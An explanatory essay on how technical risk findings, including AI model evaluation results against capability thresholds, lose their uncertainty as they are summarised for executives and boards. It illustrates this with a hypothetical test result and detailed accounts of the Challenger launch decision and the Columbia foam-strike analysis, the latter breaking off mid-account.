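# Communicating technical risk findings to nonexpert executives and boards

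## How technical findings reach executives and boards

In organizations that run serious risks, the people who look for danger are usually not the ones who decide what to do about it. Engineers test a rocket's seals, analysts estimate how much a bank's portfolio could lose in a bad week, and researchers measure what a new AI model can do. An executive, a committee or a board of directors then decides whether to approve the launch, the trade or the release. These decision-makers rarely see the raw results. Most of what they know about the danger comes from a chart, a color rating, a one-page summary or a ten-minute briefing from a colleague.

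AI companies now face this old problem too. Before releasing a model, they run evaluations, which test what it can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. They compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company's own policy calls for stronger safeguards or further review. Few directors could follow the tests in detail, just as few bank directors could follow the mathematics of a trading book. The evidence on this problem from banking and spaceflight is older than the evidence from AI, and in places much better.

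### Who decides what

At least four people or groups handle a finding. The tester decides what the test measured and how far to trust it. The team lead collects results from several tests, picks out the ones that matter and usually drafts a recommendation. The executive decides whether to go ahead, wait, add safeguards or stop. The board decides how much risk the company should accept and whether management is handling it well enough that the board doesn't need to intervene. Most directors have other jobs and meet only a few times a year, so they depend on the people below them more than anyone else in the chain does.

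*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy that described how findings would reach the board. Staff would compile a "Capability Report" with their findings and deployment recommendations for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the official in charge of the policy. Those two would make the decision, then send it with the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board. Directors would therefore learn of the decision after the executives had made it, but could use the report to check the reasoning.

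### Four ways for a finding to fail

When a decision goes wrong and somebody in the organization knew better, one of four things has usually happened:

1. Nobody sent the finding upward.
2. Somebody sent it but left out how uncertain it was.
3. It arrived complete, and the decision-maker misread it.
4. The decision-maker understood it and went ahead anyway.

Only the first three are failures of communication. An executive who knows the odds and overrules the engineers may be reckless or right, but a clearer chart would not have changed the decision. Preventing bad decisions of this kind, if it is possible, depends on who holds the authority and what they stand to gain. A company that treats every overruled warning as a communication problem will overlook these causes.

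The four failures are hard to tell apart afterwards because, from outside, each looks like an organization that had the information and acted as if it did not. Engineers have an interest in saying that they told the executives, who have an interest in denying it. More than one failure can also occur in a single evening, as the arguments over the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger show. A finding can stay at the bottom of the organization because people dislike reporting bad news, but also because a tester thinks the result is too preliminary to pass on or the report template has no place for it.

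### Why somebody has to shorten the report

Sending executives and boards every finding fails because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. The economist Herbert Simon made this argument about information in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) excerpts at length. He wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Most of the effort a report requires therefore falls on its readers. A new reporting unit saves the rest of the organization effort only if it takes in more information than it puts out.

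The political economist Anthony Downs held that the longer people's messages are, the fewer people an official can hear from in a given period, a rule that Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* cites from one of his books. If every team doubles the length of its board paper and the directors' reading time stays fixed, they can read papers from only half as many teams. A complete account of one risk may then leave them no time to read about another.

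In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) had to condense an analysis of about 180,000 words into the 3,300 that the American Economic Association allowed. He listed the main hypotheses "denuded of all explanatory material," so readers had to take the reasoning on trust.

Organization theorists use the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when a person draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The term comes from James March and Herbert Simon's *Organizations* (1993), first published in 1958. *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* (Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues, 2019) counts the book among the most influential in management research, but notes that critics have found it too general. The person who wrote the summary still knows about the doubts, but the next reader sees a statement that looks like a fact. That reader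 can trust the writer or ask for the evidence, but cannot judge the statement on its own. The writer therefore has a fair amount of power over the decision, often without having asked for it.

Each person who shortens or rewords a finding for a more senior reader has a chance to distort it. Downs hypothesized that these distortions tend to accumulate rather than cancel out as the number of levels grows, and that people at the top of a tall hierarchy may end up with a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Downs offered no data for these hypotheses in the paper.

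A summary has to leave out some details, and its writer must choose which. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of "felicitous falsehoods", which are simplifications that are not strictly true but are true enough for the decision in hand. By that standard, the writer may leave out only details that could not change the decision.

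### An invented example: 6 successes in 40 trials

In a hypothetical case, an AI company tests whether a new model can carry out a hazardous task, such as one stage of a cyberattack. Company policy calls for stronger safeguards if the model's success rate is 20% or more. The model succeeds in 6 of 40 trials, a rate of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29%. This interval is the range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with the test result. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

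The 20% threshold is well inside that range, so the test does not establish whether the model's true success rate is above or below it. A model whose true rate was exactly 20% would still score 6 or lower in about 29% of such tests, and one whose true rate was 25% would do so in about 10%. Two more successes would have put the score on the threshold.

The team lead's summary, "15%, below the threshold," is accurate but already omits the most important detail, the number of trials. The team lead could have written the same words if the testers had counted 60 successes in 400 trials, but the interval would then have run from about 12% to 19%, entirely below the threshold. That result would support going ahead without the extra safeguards, whereas the actual result supports running more trials. A reader of the summary cannot tell which result the company has.

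The executive summary shortens this to "below threshold," which also leaves out how far the score was from the threshold. A model that failed all 40 trials would get the same description as one that succeeded in 7. The meaning also shifts slightly, because the team lead was describing a score, while "below threshold" sounds like a description of the model.

The board paper then rates the matter "low risk." The threshold concerned an ability, but risk also depends on who could get hold of the model, how much harm the task could do, and whether the safeguards work. The risk may be low, but the 40 trials did not measure it. A director reading the paper cannot tell that there was a threshold, that the result was close to it, or that a few more days of testing might have resolved the question. If the score stayed at 15%, the testers would need about 250 trials to bring the top of the interval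 under 20%.

The rating also makes it hard to hold anyone to account later. In *Communicating Uncertainty*, published by Issues in Science and Technology, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes officials who warn of a pandemic that never comes. If they meant a 70% chance, the outcome is surprising and they may look alarmist, but it is what they expected if they meant 10%. Listeners who never heard a number cannot tell which they meant. Similarly, if a release rated "low risk" went wrong, the board that approved it could not tell whether the team had judged badly or been unlucky.

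Nobody in this story lied, and each writer could defend their wording as a fair summary of the document they were working from. They also had room to include the uncertainty, since any board paper could fit this sentence: "The model succeeded in 6 of 40 trials, which is below our 20% limit, but 40 trials are too few to show whether the true success rate is also below it."

### How the doubt drops out

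The best evidence that ordinary people do this, without any motive to mislead, comes from *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025). In online experiments with more than 5,000 participants, the researchers paid some people to listen to a one-minute economic forecast and pass it on faithfully in a voice message. Each forecast predicted a rise or a fall, and sounded well or poorly supported. Other participants heard an original or a retelling and reported what they believed.

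Retelling shrank the difference that listeners perceived between high and low forecasts by 34%, and between reliable and unreliable forecasts by 91%. Only about a third of the retellings mentioned reliability in any form. Even among the longest tenth, which were about as long as the originals, fewer than 30% mentioned it. Retelling also made unreliable forecasts sound more reliable and reliable ones sound less so. An organization that loses track of reliability will therefore neglect some well-founded warnings and accept some poorly founded reassurance.

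When Graeber and colleagues asked participants afterwards, they could still say how reliable the original had been, and on average they rated that information as just as important as the forecast itself. It had not come to mind while they were talking. The gap disappeared when the researchers put a reminder on the recording screen to communicate both.

The participants retold voice messages from memory, whereas an engineer can write a summary with the test record open, so the 91% figure should not be applied to boardrooms. The engineer may also have reasons to hide doubt that the participants lacked, such as a wish to look competent. But the direction of the result matches at least one serious case involving written reports. Graeber and colleagues cite a RAND review of the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons. The review found that qualifiers in the full report had been dropped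 from its executive summary and that officials treated the conclusions "increasingly definitively" as the draft moved up.

If reminders work, the forms people fill in matter, and some current AI forms do little to remind people to report uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) looks at AI impact cards, which are short summaries of a system for people outside the team that built it. One design, based on the European Union's AI Act, has entries for the likelihood and severity of a harm but little on how uncertain those judgments are. Executives can provide the reminder themselves by asking about uncertainty. They may have to make a habit of it, since Graeber and colleagues found that in a large collection of everyday British conversations, people requesting information almost never asked how reliable it was.

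### When the full finding arrives and the reader gets it wrong

If the invented company had sent its directors the full result of 15%, with an interval of 7% to 29% and a threshold of 20%, a director with no statistical training might have thought the model succeeds 7% of the time on some days and 29% on others. Another might have looked only at the 15%. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that highly technical results with little context can leave decision-makers less sure of what to do, and that leaders mostly need simple "gists" about value and risk. That seems right but incomplete, because "low risk" was also a gist, and it left out the uncertainty that a gist needs to convey.

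Testers can do some of the interpreting for readers in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a reporting checklist on which evaluators state which decisions a result will inform and which outcomes would trigger which actions. The invented company could have written, before the first trial, that it would treat the model as over the threshold whenever the interval included 20%. The directors would then have needed to know only that the rule applied.

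Rules of this sort cover only the situations their writers foresaw. Barrett and colleagues try to specify what a decision-maker has to understand in other situations: the argument that the system is safe, the system itself and its surroundings, the decision, and the way someone has framed that decision. For example, a decision could be framed as whether to release a system, or as whom to release it to and when. They propose that decision-makers show they understand each of these by explaining it, reasoning with it, predicting from it, challenging it and revising it. In the invented case, a director who understood the result could predict what two more successes would have meant. The standard is demanding, and Barrett and colleagues have devised such tests but have not yet given them to anyone.

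### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method fully captures how technical findings reach executives and boards. Accident inquiries provide the most direct evidence, because investigators can collect the actual slides and memos, question the people who wrote them, and trace a finding from the test bench to the decision. But inquiries follow disasters, and rarely examine the many cases where an equally thin summary reached executives and no disaster followed, so they cannot establish how often poor reporting leads to harm. The record can also be wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Theorizing disaster*, describes how reconstructing the Challenger decision exposed mistakes in the documents and turned the study into a revisionist account.

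Mathematics can show that a way of reporting must lose information, whoever uses it. The calculation that 6 in 40 fits a true rate on either side of 20% holds for every company and board, but it can't show whether a given board would notice. Experiments can test that by changing a single feature of a message and measuring what readers do differently, as the experiment with the reminder on the recording screen did. These experiments are artificial, because the participants are usually unfamiliar with the subject, with small sums at stake and no boss.

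Interviews and surveys reach people that experiments miss, including working engineers and directors, and can reveal beliefs and fears that people don't write down. But the results depend on who agrees to answer, what they remember, and what they are willing to admit. For example, a director who unknowingly misread a report will tell a surveyor that the reporting is fine.

Company documents show what a firm has promised to do and, when it publishes its reports, what it chose to write down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the Anthropic policy 75% on having a system for gathering risk data and reporting it to senior management and the board. The policy plainly stated that the reporting would happen, but it was unclear how much the company combined its risk data first. Such a policy reveals even less about how executives understood the reports. Barrett and colleagues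 think the gap between what is documented and what is understood is widening. A good safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, used to be fair evidence that its writers understood the system. Teams now work under greater time pressure, and AI can produce a coherent document that no one involved has thought through.

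## The Challenger launch teleconference of January 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven astronauts aboard died. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. A presidential commission led by former secretary of state William Rogers later collected the engineers' charts and questioned many of the people who had argued over them. The commission's records document the warning almost hour by hour, although the participants disagree about parts of what happened.

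### The joint and its seals

Thiokol built each booster in steel segments, which crews stacked at the launch site. At each "field joint," where two segments met, a pair of rubber O-rings ran around the booster to keep the hot gas in. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts and seal it. The secondary ring was a backup, and a layer of putty shielded both from the heat.

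Tests in 1977 showed that the pressure bent the metal in the joint so that the gap widened when it should have closed. The secondary ring could then stop sealing within a fraction of a second. In December 1982 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, moved the joint to "Criticality 1," the category for parts that have no backup and whose failure could kill the crew.

The primary ring therefore had to seal almost at once, but cold rubber is stiff. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. In early 1985 his colleague Arnold Thompson squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) report that the ring stayed in contact with the plates at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and lost contact for more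 than ten minutes at 50°F.

### The evening of January 27

Chapter V of the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) quotes the teleconference participants at length. On January 27, NASA called off a launch because of crosswinds and aimed for 9:38 the next morning. At a 2 p.m. meeting, managers worried about what the cold might do to water drains and fire-suppression equipment at the pad, but nobody mentioned the O-rings.

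Thiokol's engineers in Utah met after hearing the forecast of about 26°F at launch. By Thiokol's calculation, the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. The engineers phoned Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at Kennedy Space Center in Florida. McDonald asked them to prepare charts and recommend a minimum temperature, and told them that it "should be an engineering decision, not a program management decision."

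Two listeners came away from the first conference call, at 5:45 p.m., with different impressions. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, heard Thiokol advising a delay. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard "some questions and issues" that the right people should look into. Lovingood suggested warning the program manager one level up, but Reinartz decided against it.

The engineers then had about three hours to make their charts. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, remembered "some 14" charts, as did Boisjoly, while the design critic Edward Tufte later counted 13. Some were handwritten. According to McDonald, the main call began before all of them had arrived by fax. Boisjoly had reused one chart unchanged from an earlier presentation in Washington. It summarized the main worries about the joint but also gave the reasons for continuing to fly.

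The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. with 34 people at three sites. The engineers went through the history of seal damage and explained why cold rings would seal more slowly. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the concern. He said he couldn't, but that he knew the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base." Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, closed by recommending against a launch with O-rings below 53°F.

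Marshall's managers did not accept the reasoning. Hardy said he was "appalled," but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, found the data inconclusive. He argued that NASA had flown 24 times without a launch rule about joint temperature, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. By his own account, he may have said that such a rule could ground the shuttle until April.

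Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for the boosters, asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted about half an hour. According to Boisjoly's account in the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, the general manager, Jerry Mason, said softly as soon as the line was muted that they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers but stopped when he saw that he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot and didn't get through either. Mason then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat." Four executives made the final decision without polling the engineers.

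The Thiokol managers argued for launching because O-rings had sealed in tests with cuts about three times as deep as the worst relevant erosion, and because the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed. Kilminster read this out when the call resumed at about 11 p.m. In the fax that followed, Thiokol conceded that colder rings would be harder and take longer to seat, but called the temperature data "not conclusive." Nobody spoke when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and Boisjoly was too upset to remember the question afterward.

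### Who was never told

Launch approvals went up through four levels. Contractors certified their hardware at Level IV, and project managers such as Mulloy and Reinartz worked at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, was at Level I.

Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich at about 11:30 that night and told him that rough seas might keep ships from recovering parts of the boosters. They did not mention the argument they had just finished, because Mulloy regarded it as "a Level III issue that had been resolved." At about 5 a.m. they spoke to William Lucas, the director of Marshall, who was outside the launch chain. Lucas came away believing that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold and that everyone now agreed there was no problem.

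Rogers later asked Aldrich, Moore, the launch director Gene Thomas and the director of the Kennedy Space Center whether they had known before the launch that Thiokol had objected. All four said no. The Rogers Commission judged it "highly unlikely" that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

Aldrich and Moore would not have learned of the O-ring problem from the regular paperwork either. Marshall had placed a formal launch constraint on the seals in July 1985, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row without their knowledge. The readiness documents for Challenger, several inches thick, did not mention the problem. Five days before the launch, staff had marked it as closed in Marshall's tracking system, which Mulloy said was a mistake.

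A different warning did reach Aldrich that morning, but its wording weakened it. Ice had formed all over the launch tower, and executives at Rockwell, which built the orbiter, thought that flying pieces might damage the heat tiles. Their president in California told them to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered a launch unsafe. At the 9 a.m. meeting, one of his vice presidents said that "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly." Aldrich took this to mean a small extra risk that nobody could quantify, from a company that was not asking him to stop. The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, though it also criticized NASA's response. The ice did not cause the accident, but an executive or board member could easily mistake a similarly worded warning for routine caution.

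### Why the data looked inconclusive

The engineers relied mainly on the flight of January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F. Hot gas had blown past the primary ring in two field joints, a fault that engineers call "blow-by." But blow-by had also occurred in October 1985, when the O-rings were at 75°F. McDonald conceded in the Rogers Commission's *Hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) that the next-worst blow-by in a field joint had come at about the highest temperature of any launch. Because blow-by had occurred on both a cold flight and a warm one, temperature seemed not to matter.

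Boisjoly answered that the cold flight was much worse. It had left jet-black grease along 80 degrees of one joint's circumference and 110 degrees of another's, while the warm flight had left light gray soot along 30 to 40 degrees. He pointed this out on the call and again during the break, but the comparison rested on only two flights.

Thiokol had also fired test motors on the ground with O-rings between 47°F and 50°F, and the O-rings had sealed. That made 53°F hard to defend as the temperature where danger began. The engineers had chosen it because it was the lowest O-ring temperature at which they had flown. Lund later explained their thinking: "we just don't know how much further we can go."

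Both sides therefore agreed that the data were inconclusive but disagreed about what to do. Inconclusive data would delay a launch if the contractor had to show that the rocket was ready, but not if it had to show that the rocket would fail. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove readiness before, and that he realized only days later that the burden of proof had switched. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, thought the call had been much like an ordinary readiness review. Nobody on the call seems to have asked which rule applied, a question that a better chart would not have answered.

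### The flights without damage

The managers had compared only the flights with seal damage, as the Rogers Commission pointed out. Seven earlier flights had suffered damage in the field joints, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and on a graph those seven show no clear trend. Adding the undamaged flights changes the picture, because all of them were warm. NASA had lost one flight's boosters at sea, which leaves 23 flights to compare:

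| O-ring temperature | Flights | Damage in a field joint | Damage in a field or nozzle joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 | 10 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with field-joint damage would be about 1 in 250. The evidence is somewhat weaker if the analyst chose to group the four coldest flights after seeing the data, but it is still strong.

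The last column also includes the O-rings where the nozzle was attached to the booster. The Rogers Commission's table of past flights shows that these were often damaged in warm weather. Counting them raises the chance of such a pattern to about 1 in 9, which is too high to convince a skeptic. There was good reason to leave them out, because the nozzle joint had a different design and a much safer backup seal. But someone drawing the graph that night would have had to decide whether to include them without knowing which joint was about to fail.

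In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley studied what NASA could have learned in advance from the 23 flights. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an event change with a quantity such as temperature. In one version they counted how many of a flight's six field joints were damaged, and in another they recorded only whether any were. Both versions showed a strong temperature effect. The statisticians estimated the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure as at least 13% at 31°F, the launch temperature, and about 2% if NASA had waited until 60°F.

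A similar calculation in the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to a 1988 review of shuttle safety, shows where such numbers come from. Its first step estimates the probability p that hot gas will erode a primary ring in a given joint at temperature t, in degrees Fahrenheit:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

The formula puts the chance that a joint's primary ring erodes at about 1% at 75°F, 33% at 53°F and 95% at 31°F. Of 24 eroded primary rings, 7 had also let gas past, and in 2 of those 7 cases the secondary ring had eroded as well. Multiplying 0.95 by 7/24 and 2/7 gives about an 8% chance per joint that the secondary ring erodes at 31°F. No eroded secondary ring had ever failed altogether, so an expert would have to estimate the chance of that. If the expert put it at one in four, the risk that at least one of the six joints would fail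 would be about 11%.

These estimates are less certain than they look. No shuttle had flown below 53°F, so the formula extrapolated 22 degrees below the data, and the 90% interval around the 95% figure ran from about 50% to 100%. The one-in-four figure is a guess. The counts of damaged rings also vary. Simonoff (1999) lists two on the coldest flight, Dalal and colleagues plotted more, and the University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* notes that the counts differ between textbooks too. But a manager didn't need a precise estimate, because a risk anywhere near 10% would have been a reason to wait a day for warmer weather.

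### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

In *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte blamed the accident on the engineers' failure to show the link between cold and O-ring damage. By his count, their charts gave temperatures for only two flights, which left out 92% of the temperature data, and no chart showed damage against temperature. He drew the graph he thought they should have shown, with a damage score for every flight. The coldest flight scored 11, and the warm flight of October 1985 scored 4. With the right graph or table, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather." The software designer Tog went further in *From Tog on Software Design*, writing that Tufte's slide would have saved the astronauts.

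Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn it. They had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two flights. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures of the other flights, along with much other data, and received none of it. This is the strongest point on either side, and it places the failure four months earlier, with whoever left that request unanswered. It also casts doubt on a detail in the introduction to the paper by Dalal and colleagues, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*. The introduction describes a graph of all seven damaged flights as important in the discussion that night, but the charts gave temperatures for only two flights.

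The reply also argues that Tufte scored the wrong thing, because the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all, and his score combined blow-by with erosion and heating. That criticism seems fair, though plotting blow-by alone would have left the engineers with very few points.

The charge that Tufte also mixed O-ring temperatures with air temperatures is less convincing. The two did differ, with the air at 64°F when the O-rings were at 53°F. But the Rogers Commission published a joint temperature for every flight, and Tufte labeled his axis as the temperature of the field joints, so he probably used those figures. Boisjoly, a co-author of the reply, was also defending his own conduct, though that doesn't make the reply wrong.

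Tufte's graph would probably have helped, because it would have addressed the objection that decided the argument, that blow-by had also occurred at 75°F. But the engineers had another argument that needed no graph. McDonald understood that Thiokol had qualified the motor only down to 40°F, and the forecast was far below that. He told Mulloy and Reinartz so at Kennedy. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called that "asinine," since tons of propellant would stay warm for hours in any weather. The sites were on mute during this exchange, so the executives in Utah did not hear it.

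### How damage became acceptable

By January 1986 many people at NASA and Thiokol no longer found a scorched O-ring alarming. The original designers had expected no hot gas to touch the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found erosion 0.053 inches deep. Thiokol later calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches and showed in the laboratory that a ring would seal with 0.095 inches gone. Managers treated the difference as a safety margin and kept flying. Mulloy told the Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half, but he was comparing the worst damage so far in a field joint with a later test in which a ring sealed with 0.125 inches gone. The Commission's executive director pointed out that the earlier reviews had relied on a margin of about 5%.

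The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance." People notice a departure from the design, analyze it, and decide it is tolerable. When nothing terrible happens, that decision becomes the baseline for judging the next departure. In Vaughan's account, the managers were mostly following NASA's rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly. The Rogers Commission was harsher and concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself to accommodate a major customer.

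Vaughan's explanation fits the years before the launch well. Thiokol and Marshall told headquarters about the erosion in detail in August 1985, and still concluded that it was safe to continue flying. It fits less well the half hour Thiokol spent on mute, when Lund abandoned a recommendation he had presented that same evening. Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts, while Boisjoly remembered cold stares. Customer pressure and a sincere belief in the safety margin may both have influenced the decision, and we can't tell from the testimony how much each mattered.

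The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, disputed the idea that the eroded rings had a safety margin in an appendix to its report. He argued that the rings were not supposed to erode, so erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint, and nobody could infer safety from how much rubber was left. He also asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. Working engineers estimated about 1 in 100, while managers went as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

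The engineers' estimate was much closer to the shuttle's final record of two losses in 135 flights. Even for a launch at 60°F, Dalal and colleagues estimated a risk of about 2% from the field joints alone. A manager who starts from 1 in 100,000 will find any single warning hard to believe. Before arguing about the cold, the people on the call could usefully have compared their estimates of the risk on a warm day.

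### Which failures occurred

The clearest failure is that nobody passed the warning up to Aldrich, Moore or Thomas. They did not know there had been a dispute, so they could not have misread the charts or overruled the engineers. Mulloy and Reinartz considered the question settled and decided it was not worth passing on.

The engineers' doubts also did not reach Lucas. Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol recommended launching, but did not say that Boisjoly and Thompson had argued against it until the managers stopped listening. By 5 a.m. Lucas believed the position was unanimous. This was a severe form of uncertainty absorption, because it removed the opposition of the people who knew the seals best. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight, which Thiokol could have told him with one more line in its fax.

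Misunderstandings contributed to the decision to launch, but the finding was also presented incompletely. Reinartz did not take the afternoon call as a recommendation to delay. Just before the break, McDonald, who opposed the launch, asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point about the secondary O-ring, and Hardy took this as support for launching. The data presented also left out some flights, which made the evidence look weaker than it was.

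The four Thiokol executives come closest to having understood the warning and gone ahead anyway, since they had heard the engineers' full case in person twice. Why they reversed the advice not to launch remains the least certain part of the story. Tufte's graph might have stopped them if they sincerely found the evidence too thin, but no improvement in the charts would have done so if they were trying to please NASA, as the Commission concluded.

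All of this evidence comes from one case and from people looking back on it after seven deaths. Nobody recorded the call, and officials who testified that they would have stopped the launch had a strong motive to believe it. One disaster also cannot show how often worried engineers turn out to be right. If the risk was 13%, Challenger would have survived a launch that cold about seven times in eight. In those cases, the executives would have made the same decision from the same charts, and would probably have taken the safe flight as further proof that the seals could withstand the cold.

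## The Columbia foam-strike briefing of January 2003

Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost a second shuttle and seven more astronauts. Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, and 81.7 seconds later a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA's *Columbia's Last Mission* (2011) puts the piece at about 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide. When Columbia reentered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered the wing through the damage and melted its aluminum frame, and the shuttle broke up.

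The Columbia engineers had two weeks to make their case, compared with one evening for the Challenger engineers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reprints many of the e-mails, log entries and meeting transcripts from those weeks, along with a slide from the engineers' briefing. The slide became so notorious that some people now blame it for the loss.

### The strike and the team that studied it

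NASA's photo analysts spotted the strike the day after launch but had no clear view of it. One camera had lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. Bob Page, who chaired the group, asked shuttle manager Wayne Hale to get pictures of the wing in orbit, which meant asking the military.

Senior managers were already unworried on the afternoon of January 17, before anyone had analyzed the strike. Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, a reprint of the Board's day-by-day account, includes a 4:28 p.m. log entry recording that the contractors would not work on the problem over the holiday weekend, partly because the wing's leading edge was so tough. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway.

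NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team, co-led by NASA engineer Rodney Rocha. The team had a deadline of January 24, but no shuttle manager directed its work. The Mission Management Team, chaired by Linda Ham, made the decisions. NASA's rules required the management team to meet every day during a flight, but it met five times in 16 days.

Tiles protected the underside of the wing from heat, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard composite, formed its heat-resistant leading edge. The foam hit one of these panels, but the engineers spent most of their effort on the tiles.

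### What the Crater model could predict

Boeing estimated tile damage with an equation called Crater, descended from a 1966 formula for the pits that micrometeoroids make:

p = 0.0195 × d × (L/d)^0.45 × ρ^0.27 × (V − V₀)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × τ^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the damage, and L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is its speed at right angles to the tile, V₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's hard coating, and S and τ are the tile's strength and density.

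Engineers had checked the Crater equation against test pieces of only up to 3 cubic inches, because nobody believed that larger debris could hit the shuttle. Boeing's upper estimate for the Columbia foam was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times the largest test piece. The Board later preferred an estimate of 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times the largest test piece. The equation could still be used to calculate a penetration depth for a piece that big, but nobody knew how accurate the result would be.

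The extrapolation mattered most for V₀, the speed at which foam would break the tile coating. *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact*, the Boeing slides by Parker, Chao and colleagues (2003), shows that a 3-cubic-inch piece needed about 208 feet per second, and smaller pieces needed more. Extending that trend to 1,920 cubic inches lowered the threshold to 33 feet per second. The foam was moving at about 720 feet per second but came in at a shallow angle. At 10 degrees, its speed perpendicular to the tile was about 125 feet per second, which was below the tested threshold but well above the extrapolated one.

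Crater predicted damage 3.4 inches deep with the extrapolated threshold and 2.5 inches deep with double that threshold. The tiles in the area were between 1.7 and 3.1 inches thick. In six of the nine cases that Parker and colleagues listed, the predicted damage was deeper than the tile was thick.

The engineers did not believe these results, for two reasons. First, Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces, so they considered it "conservative," but those tests provided almost no evidence about a piece hundreds of times bigger. Second, Crater did not account for a dense layer at the bottom of each tile, which they expected to stop the foam. This was physically plausible, but nobody had tested it against anything this large. The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here. Boeing had just moved this work from California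 to Houston, and nobody consulted the experienced group in California.

The analysis of the leading edge was weaker still. Parker and colleagues had no tests of foam against the panels, so they used a formula based on ice. It predicted that an impact at 20 degrees would cause damage 0.28 inches deep in a panel 0.233 inches thick. Another Boeing team had estimated in *Preliminary Debris Transport Assessment of Debris Impacting Orbiter Lower Surface* (Ortiz, Green and colleagues, 2003) that impact angles there could reach 22 degrees. Because foam is softer than ice, Parker and colleagues concluded that an impact at 21 degrees would be no problem. The engineers had thus discounted calculations that indicated possible disaster for both the tiles and the panels.

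### Three requests for pictures

The Debris Assessment Team knew how much depended on where the foam had hit, so on January 21 its members agreed to ask for pictures. Rocha wrote to his managers that without them the answers might range from acceptable to "horrible," and asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" His was the third request, after one from Page and one that a contractor's manager had made by phone that day. Rocha sent his through the engineering department rather than the mission's chain of command, so shuttle managers thought engineers wanted the pictures but the flight didn't need them.

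On January 22 Hale asked the military to start planning. When Ham heard, she phoned several managers to find out who had a "requirement" for pictures. None did, but she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Notes from that day record her saying "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it." She later said she had not known the team wanted pictures.

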